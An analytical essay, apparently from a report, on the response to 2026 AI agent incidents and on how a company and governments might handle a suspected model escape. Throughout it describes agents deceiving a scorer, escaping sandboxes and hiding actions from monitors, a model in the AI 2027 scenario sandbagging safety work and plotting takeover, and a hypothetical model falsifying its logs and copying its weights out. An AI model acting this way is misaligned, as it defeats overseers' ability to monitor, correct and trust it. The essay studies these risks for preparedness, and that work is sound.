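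The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a position between the two in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He thought warning shots would draw attention to the problem, but that attention might not solve it if it was hard. He also thought early warning shots would be more useful, because people could control the systems more easily then and would have longer to learn from the warnings.

The incidents of 2026 are an imperfect test of these predictions. The 2022 post was about a major disaster, but these incidents did little damage. Shlegeris imagined a system trying to escape, whereas OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

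### What the companies stopped

| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking tests | From 23 July | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Frontier models running on research computers with code or internet tools | From just after the Hugging Face attack | Varied; much of this work was still paused on 18 August |
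| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | At least 10 days |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Announced 28 September | No end date given |

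In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August but did not say when it began or ended. The company said the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

Anthropic described its pauses in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

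OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had announced the pause within five days of starting it, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to believe that training was still paused.

OpenAI used its 11-day pause in training to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether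 they could do so with more effort.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, The Straits Times reports.

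OpenAI's decision to hold back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the others because it was a response to the model's behaviour. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised actions. This is the best example from 2026 of a company giving up something valuable because it did not trust a model. But the decision covered only the release, and three days after announcing it, OpenAI was training its most capable models again.

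### What went ahead

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after admitting its role in the Hugging Face attack. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google and Business Today.

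It is hard to say how much the attack delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not published a release date, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out. Some of the delay would have happened anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required it to slow development of such a model until it had suitable safeguards. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack and would have reached that threshold even if the attack had not happened.

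The attack probably caused the two-week pause. OpenAI says it paused after the attack to harden the training systems. It attributes its wider changes to both the attack and Astra's abilities, so the longer hold on the largest run probably had both causes.

By a rough calculation, OpenAI lost at most 50 days. The hold on its largest training run lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when investigators traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and the 11 days in September bring the total to 50. The real loss was probably less, because smaller training runs and safety research continued during the hold.

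The effect on the whole field was even smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, since its researchers and computing power would mostly move to competitors. On that guess, a complete 50-day stop at one company would delay the field by less than five days. The delay could be longer if rivals depend on the leading company's ideas, but it would still be small.

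OpenAI's new rules may matter more than its pauses. The company now requires stronger evidence throughout training, not just before release, that a model behaves as intended. Strict enforcement would slow development whenever the evidence was poor. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, and it restarted its largest run 10 days after describing the new standard.

The pessimists were right that companies would patch the problem and continue, but largely wrong that they would explain it away. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented and said it should have responded sooner. Astral Codex Ten quotes Sam Altman saying, "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Google came closer to explaining the problem away when it compared its Gemini break-ins to a bug bounty.

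Some companies also seem to be treating the danger as a reason to build more. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most security work, "including defending against other models". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards selling AI for cyber-defence as a critical source of revenue. Defenders do need good tools, so this isn't just an excuse. But OpenAI, the company most embarrassed by the attack, can also make money from the fear of more attacks.

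### Why a company that wants a slowdown may not stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers an explanation based on game theory. It models a race between two companies in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both alike. If the companies learn that a disaster would be worse than they expected, winning and losing look worse by the same amount, so neither company has less reason to try to win.

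In a simplified version with assumed figures, the first company to build a very powerful AI gains 100 if the system is safe, and its rival gains nothing. Each company has a 90% chance of building a safe system, and both companies lose *D* if the system is unsafe.

- Winning the race is worth 90 − 0.1*D* on average.
- Losing it is worth −0.1*D*.
- The difference is 90, whether *D* is 100 or 1,000.

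A warning can even speed up the race. If a company thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has 90%, the advantage of winning is 95 + 0.05*D*, where *D* is the harm a disaster would cause. That advantage rises from 100 to 145 when *D* rises from 100 to 1,000. Each company may believe it is the more careful one, in which case a greater danger gives each of them more reason to win the race.

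The result changes if the companies can agree to stop together. Suppose each gets zero if both stop and has an even chance of winning if they race. Racing is worth 45 − 0.1*D* to each company on average, which is 35 when *D* is 100 but −55 when *D* is 1,000. After a warning, each company may therefore believe that it would be better off if both stopped, but still be unwilling to stop alone.

This fits what executives said in 2026 better than the idea that they were insincere. It fits OpenAI's pauses less well, since OpenAI stopped without any agreement. OpenAI probably stopped because some of the harm from an escape falls mainly on the company responsible, which faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot would work only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs, such as legal liability or an agreement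 to share the winner's profits.

### Letters, essays and the White House

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nearly 1,400 people had signed by the end of August, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their company accounts.

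The letter does not ask anyone to pause. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer, reads it as an attempt to show that many people in the industry would stop if everyone else did. In his view, reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, the US government could solve this coordination problem among American companies by regulating them. A deal with China would be much harder. It would need a treaty that served both countries' interests, and technology to check, for example, that neither was secretly training a model above an agreed size.

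The attack probably helped the letter but wasn't its main cause, since some of the groups that welcomed the letter had been campaigning for a slowdown long before July. Companies also supported conflicting aims. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered a second open letter that summer, on the importance of models that anyone can download. OpenAI supported that one too, according to Astral Codex Ten. Governments would find it harder to control the pace of development if powerful models were freely available, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

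Platformer reports that some investors objected that talk of a slowdown was an attempt by the leading companies to secure rules that would protect them from competitors. Companies do sometimes seek regulation for that reason. The objection is less convincing when applied to the employees who signed, since many of them would lose money if their own company had to slow down.

On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days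 after the essay. This was consistent with what Amodei had promised, because he had not committed Anthropic to slowing down alone.

Companies could commit more firmly to a pause without stopping first. Protesters led by Michael Trazzi marched on AI companies' headquarters to demand that their chief executives formally promise to pause if every competitor did. Astral Codex Ten supports that demand and suggests that each company also set up a team to work out the details of a joint slowdown. The promise would require little of a company unless its competitors also paused, so a refusal would suggest that the company is unwilling to pause even if the others do.

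In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. None of the reported commitments limits how fast the companies train or release models.

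### Bills and laws

The day after OpenAI's admission, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the attack would finally lead to AI safety regulation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the most direct response in Congress. Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack as one of the reasons for the bill.

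The 15-page bill would apply only to large companies, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. These companies would have to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis.

The bill would fill part of a gap in American law, which gives no official a clear power to stop a runaway model. It would have done less about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could already stop its agents on 27 June and its staff decided not to. The bill would have helped only if somebody outside the company had known enough to make the request.

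None of the federal bills that followed the attack is known to have become law by December. California and New York adopted their reporting laws in 2025, so the incidents of 2026 didn't prompt them. The clearest official reactions have been lawsuits, investigations and the new task force, all of which rely on existing powers. On 3 August state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about reports of internal "red flags" before the attack. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that attempted escapes and AI hacking were already public knowledge, so officials had also been warned. The essay asks what makes an incident clear enough for decision-makers to act on.

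*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's disappointment after expecting politicians to crack down once the danger became real. The author thinks society has mostly failed to react, but still hopes that this attack will prompt a response. Laws usually take longer than five months to pass, so it is too early to say that this hope is mistaken.

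### A last warning or a security failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. She had seen more than a thousand agents cooperate on long projects to deceive a scorer. She thinks another jump of that size in ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. She expects that they will probably be capable of doing so within six months of her writing, by about the end of February 2027. She thinks they could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security and eventually control its research. She said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer.

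Her six-month forecast covers only the first step, not a takeover. The warning might be the last because agents that tried to hide from people as well as from an automated scorer could leave much less evidence. Carlsmith similarly argued in 2022 that more capable systems might produce fewer warning shots whether or not they had become safer.

The Associated Press reports that critics of the industry attribute many of these incidents to ordinary security lapses by companies. On this view, companies should run hacking tests on isolated machines, fix known flaws and monitor the logs. Considerable evidence supports this view. One contractor's mistake let several companies' models reach the internet during hacking tests, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. OpenAI blamed the September escape on a configuration error.

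Cotra accepts that better security helps, but told Axios that relying on it alone is a "losing battle" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are still inclined to cheat, will look for whatever holes remain. She wants research into removing that inclination, along with minimum standards for every company.

The two sides disagree most about whether containment can improve as fast as capability. OpenAI's experience so far supports Cotra's side. An agent got out in September after two months of repairs, and the company then found more ways out in its own tests. A fully disconnected machine would be much safer, but companies also want to train agents for work that requires the internet, which can't be done entirely offline.

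Some evidence suggests that developers can change a model's motives. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and had just trained Astra to avoid this behaviour, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Within a month OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, so the improvement apparently did not carry over reliably to the next version.

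The small amount of damage is weak evidence for either side. Astral Codex Ten criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from it, and compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison assumes that worse is coming, which is the point in dispute. Still, the harm one group of agents did in July is a poor guide to what more capable agents could do later.

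Cotra's suggestion that this might be the last warning looks too pessimistic so far. OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes, and its researchers saw the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. But if agents began to hide successfully, people would record fewer incidents, and companies might take that as evidence that their repairs had worked.

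## How might the weeks after a graver warning unfold?

In 2026 the agents left traces that people could follow, and the incidents ended once somebody shut the agents down. No company has publicly reported a model that left a working copy of itself outside the company's systems. The evidence on how people would respond to such a case comes from written scenarios and from exercises in which participants play the officials in charge.

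### The memo and the vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing most of OpenBrain's research. An older model, Agent-3, tests Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to it improves its work on some safety problems. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing this work badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. But these tools often raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

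The safety researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but after employees protest, it instead sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

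The committee hears from the worried researchers and from colleagues who find the evidence inconclusive. The chief executive suggests a compromise, with more safety training and better monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the model designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. In 2030, AI systems kill almost everyone. In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate saved versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions. Their lies contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

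Only two committee members would have to change their minds to turn one result into the other. Sensible people could plausibly vote either way on this evidence. OpenAI's on-call staff had clearer evidence on 27 June 2026 and still let a test continue. It is less plausible that so much would depend on one vote, since a real committee could meet again the following week.

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It doesn't recommend either of its endings, although its writers think slowing down is the better choice. They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4. They consider an escape from the data centre less likely than quiet sabotage, because a trusted model has a lot to lose if people notice it has escaped. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such systems to arrive, but their median estimates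 were somewhat later.

AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind and explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted shutdown. Both changes make the committee's decision harder, because OpenBrain would lose its lead sooner if it paused, and a shutdown order might not work. In July 2026, the group proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

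### What officials do in exercises

RAND's exercise on loss of control begins after people have died. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US President on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

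The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could not easily do all three, so participants also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating suspicious data centres and protecting military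 communications.

They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. When they discussed which infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Two groups considered what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

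*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were misusing a model whose developer had the government's public backing. The officials faced problems that would also arise in a loss of control. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting the government's own mistake.

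The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran an exercise that started at an earlier and more uncertain stage. In *Responding to the Unknown*, participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company and later saw signs of foreign interference.

These exercises are better at revealing gaps in preparation than at showing which response would work. Girven, describing 52 runs of RAND's AI crisis exercises, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Participants risked nothing by being wrong. In the RAND game, the organisers had also decided that the rogue agents were real, so no group could discover that it had overreacted. But when experienced officials don't know who could switch off a vulnerable system, the government may well have no usable plan for doing so.

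A written scenario shows that one chain of events is coherent, and it can draw attention to a decision that planners had missed. That doesn't make the chain likely, and each extra detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as written.

### A plan for the first 72 hours

A proposal published online in 2026 divides the first three days after an incident into four periods. It is an early draft that invites criticism.

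| Hours | Main task |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | The company saves its logs, records which versions of the model were involved, pauses access where possible and avoids settling on an explanation |
| 6–24 | The company writes a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, and an independent evaluator checks the evidence |
| 24–48 | More experts assess the danger, and officials decide whether to halt access, warn other companies or contact foreign governments |
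| 48–72 | The public learns whether the company has paused access, who is investigating and when the next update will come |

The proposal's most useful idea is that doubts and disagreements should stay in the report as it moves up to decision-makers. In *AI 2027* the committee at least hears both sides, but an executive who receives a summary without the disagreements may not know there were any. The proposal also gives experts and officials different jobs. Experts can say what probably happened and how bad it could become, but they have no special authority to decide what losses society should accept.

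The plan may be too slow for a suspected escape, because it gives officials no decision to make until the second day. If a copy of a model might be outside the company, somebody has to try to contain it within the first few hours. In July OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its agents. The plan also relies on evaluators and officials having access and authority that the law in most places doesn't guarantee.

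### A hypothetical case

The following case is hypothetical, and its technical figures are assumptions. In January 2027, just after the New York and Illinois reporting laws have taken effect, an American company is training an unreleased model. The model already helps monitor the company's security. A smaller product derived from it sorts patients' messages for several hospitals. The company's closest rival is about two months behind.

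At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer compares the model's record of its weekend work with a log from the company's network equipment, which the model cannot edit. The model's record lists routine tests, but the network log shows that 600 gigabytes of data went to a rented server in the Netherlands on Saturday night.

The transfer was too small to contain the model's full weights, which take up 2,000 gigabytes, but large enough to contain a compressed copy, which would need about 500 gigabytes and work slightly less well.

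The engineer knows that the model's record is false and that data left the company. Nobody yet knows what the data was or whether anything is running on the Dutch server. A hacker or an employee may have directed the model, in which case the company has to find that person.

### The first six hours

By ten o'clock the engineer, the on-call security team and its manager know about the warning. If the company has a rule like OpenAI's, they can pause the model without asking an executive. The federal practices recommend pausing it and preserving the evidence. No law yet requires them to tell a government, unless they have reason to think somebody is in imminent danger.

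Pausing the model does not shut down the Dutch server. The company cannot order the hosting firm to act, but it can phone the firm, explain that the server may hold stolen data, and ask it to disconnect the machine and preserve its contents. Most hosting firms can suspend a customer they suspect of abuse. A police request would carry more weight but take longer.

Executives may want to delay the call until they know more, because it would reveal the problem to an outsider. But a 500-gigabyte copy takes about 67 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, so a running copy could move five times in six hours. The call may already be too late to contain it, because it could have left at any time since Saturday night. The company should still call, because the server's records could show whether a copy ever ran there and where it went.

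The hospitals' product is another difficulty, because it may share the larger model's tendencies, but switching it off could delay urgent messages from patients. In most of the 2026 incidents, stopping the agents meant ending a test, which did customers no harm. Tech Policy Press (2024) published a set of graded responses for models already in use. A company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some features or restrict what customers may use it for, with a full shutdown as the last resort.

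The company could stop the product from acting on its own but let hospital staff keep using it to sort messages. Switching the hospitals to an older model not involved in the incident would be better, if the company had kept one ready. Without a replacement, the company would have to either keep running a model that might be dangerous or withdraw it, which would certainly disrupt the hospitals' work.

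### From six to 72 hours

By Monday evening the chief executive and probably some directors know. Investigators have to read several months of the model's work to see what else is missing from its records. Only an AI system can read that much in three days, and the one best able to interpret the work is the model under suspicion. METR faced a milder form of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which Sol had taken part.

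The investigators should start by using an older model or one from another developer, even if it misses things. They could then question isolated copies of the suspect model, as the researchers do in *AI 2027*. In that story, the copies first give the same answer because each picks the simplest lie, that the research is too complicated for people to understand. They contradict each other only when the researchers ask detailed follow-up questions. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence of honesty, but contradictions are a good reason to keep the model switched off.

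Staff also have to recheck any security alert that the model has dismissed since it began monitoring the company's systems. OpenAI's investigators did not have this problem in July, because the agents they were investigating were not responsible for the company's security.

The legal position is clearer than it was for the Hugging Face break-in. The model gave its developer a false record of its actions, and did so outside any test designed to provoke deception, which is close to what the state laws describe. The company's lawyers could still argue that catastrophic risk has not "materially increased" unless a copy of the model actually left the company. If the company cautiously treats the incident as reportable, it must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which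 expressly includes a model copying its own weights out of the company.

One team of investigators may think that a faulty backup job sent the data and a logging error hid it, while another thinks the model copied itself. The chief executive has to decide whom to tell before they have settled the question. Waiting gives any copy that exists more time, and it keeps other companies and hosting firms from searching their own systems, where some of the best evidence may be.

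### Where the case divides

By the end of the third day, the case could be heading in any of three directions.

| Branch | Decision that leads to it | Evidence that makes it more likely | Evidence that makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed, contained and disclosed within days | The company has the server disconnected and calls in outsiders before it is sure | The server is intact and its records show no onward transfers | The server's records have gaps |
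| Ambiguous, kept internal and leaked weeks later | Executives wait for proof before telling anyone outside | There is a plausible innocent explanation, and the company has overruled worried staff | The hosting firm or a victim already knows |
| A copy beyond the company's reach | Nobody secures the server before the copy moves | The server is empty, or somebody finds computing that no customer can explain | The server's complete records show that the data never moved on |

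The company makes the decisions that lead to the first two branches, but by Monday morning it may be unable to prevent the third if the copy moved elsewhere over the weekend. A prompt phone call can make the third branch less likely but can't rule it out.

### If the company confirms it quickly

The hosting firm disconnects the server on Monday afternoon. On Wednesday an independent evaluator and Dutch investigators examine the disk and find a compressed copy of the model. The server lacked the specialised chips needed to run it, and they find no sign that the data went anywhere else. The company informs US and European officials the same day. On Friday it announces the incident, giving the main facts without speculating about the model's motives.

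Two weeks after the discovery, the public and the regulators know what happened, and other AI companies are searching their own logs for similar transfers. The company's executives still decide when to resume training. If they wait, the loss is mainly commercial, and they have time to find out why the model made the copy. If they restart too soon, they may repeat OpenAI's mistake of 7 July.

After a three-month pause the company may no longer be in the lead, because its rival was only two months behind and had no reason to stop. The pause of a few weeks in 2026 probably didn't change which company was ahead, but this one could. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about the development of AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Participants who thought that being first would bring an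 advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials who think the same way might press the company to restart early.

If the rival then trains a similar model by similar methods, the pause will have moved the danger to another company. The company that paused should therefore tell its rival privately what went wrong, even though this helps a competitor. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President instead shuts down the five leading American competitors' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This happens only because the competitors' leaders agree to join OpenBrain in return for a share of control. A government that tried this without their consent would probably face years of lawsuits.

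### If the company waits for proof

Executives decide on Monday that a faulty backup is the most likely explanation, and nobody calls the hosting firm. The rental ends on Friday, and the firm deletes the server's contents. Engineers retrain the model, and afterward its records match the network log, which may mean only that it has learned to avoid that particular mismatch.

After two weeks, about 40 employees know something about the incident. The directors have heard that staff "resolved a logging anomaly". California's 15-day deadline is about to pass, and the company's lawyers advise that there is nothing to report without a confirmed copy. The engineer who found the mismatch writes a memo disagreeing.

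The executives have reason to be cautious. A false announcement that a model had escaped could frighten hospitals into dropping a useful product and make the company less credible in a real emergency. But they could ask an independent evaluator to examine the evidence in confidence, or send regulators a short notice saying that they aren't sure whether the model has escaped. Neither step requires a public announcement.

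In the fifth week somebody leaks the memo to a newspaper. Officials, customers and the rival learn that the company suspected an escape, but nobody can tell them whether one took place, because the deleted server was the best source of evidence. The public also sees the case for alarm before it sees the reply, and the worried employee who wrote the memo may have overstated the evidence.

The company also kept using the model during those five weeks to write code, check security alerts and help train its successor, so investigators now have to examine all of that work too. In *AI 2027* the successor is the main danger, because Agent-4 uses its position in the company to shape the next model. Each week of continued use makes the investigation larger, even if the model turns out to have done nothing wrong.

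Three months after the discovery, state attorneys general have issued subpoenas and Congress wants testimony. The government may demand a say in the company's decisions, as it does in the scenario. Officials still have to choose between searching for a copy that may not exist and assuming that it doesn't. In this branch, the company's silence does more lasting harm than the original uncertainty, which the server's contents could have resolved in a week.

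### If a copy is beyond the company's reach

The hosting firm answers the call on Monday, but the server is empty. The firm's records show the data went to three other machines in two countries, and one of the firms that own those machines does not respond. The company tells the White House that evening.

From this point the company can identify the model and explain its capabilities, but it can't contain the copies. Within two weeks several governments and most large hosting firms know about them, and rumours have probably reached the public. Each government can act on the machines in its own territory if its laws allow. American officials have no clear legal power suited to this emergency, but hosting firms would probably cooperate anyway.

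Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an uncontrolled AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. A copy that is a few days old would depend mainly on data centres and networks, so the search should begin with data centres that have suitable chips. Hosting firms could look for large amounts of computing that no known customer ordered, or that somebody paid for with stolen accounts. This search would do little harm if the alarm was false.

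Gruetzemacher points out that when copies of an AI system are abroad, governments must either cooperate or violate each other's sovereignty. Cooperation is risky because if American officials tell another government that a copy of a leading American model is on its territory, that government might keep it. Smith and colleagues found that participants in every run of the robot exercise wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI and thought it would help to set one up before a crisis. A government that finds a copy would be more likely to hand it over or destroy it if the two countries had already agreed what to do.

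Suppose two weeks pass and nobody detects any activity by the copies. Some experts tell officials the copies are inert files on forgotten disks. Others say they are waiting. Both theories predict silence, so further silence would do little to settle the argument. Officials could ask each side what evidence would change its mind. Unexplained payments for computing time, for example, would count against the theory that the copies are inert.

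Officials can search data centres, cancel stolen credentials and warn the operators of critical infrastructure even if experts disagree about whether the copies of the system are inert. The disagreement matters much more if somebody proposes shutting down a national network, because a shutdown would be a disaster if the copies were inert.

At this point, researchers could run the company's original model on isolated machines, recreate the situation a copy would be in and see what it tended to do. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed the attack from UK AISI's test. The results would be imperfect because the model might detect that it was being tested. But if executives had deleted the model in the first hours to show they were in control, they would have destroyed the best guide to how the copies might behave.

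Suppose that after three months investigators have found two of the three copies. Gruetzemacher's advice to keep restrictions in place until the threat is gone would be hard to follow, because the third copy could fit on a few ordinary disks and nobody may ever be able to prove it is gone. Officials would need a practical standard for lifting restrictions, such as several months of monitoring every large data centre without finding a copy.

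Rival companies would press officials to lift the restrictions sooner. They could argue that the best defence against an escaped model is a more capable one, and some participants in every run of RAND's exercise wanted to develop defensive AI quickly. The argument has some merit, since a copy that can't improve itself will fall behind newer models. But the rivals' new models may have the same flaw, and officials would have little evidence either way unless an outside evaluator had tested them too.
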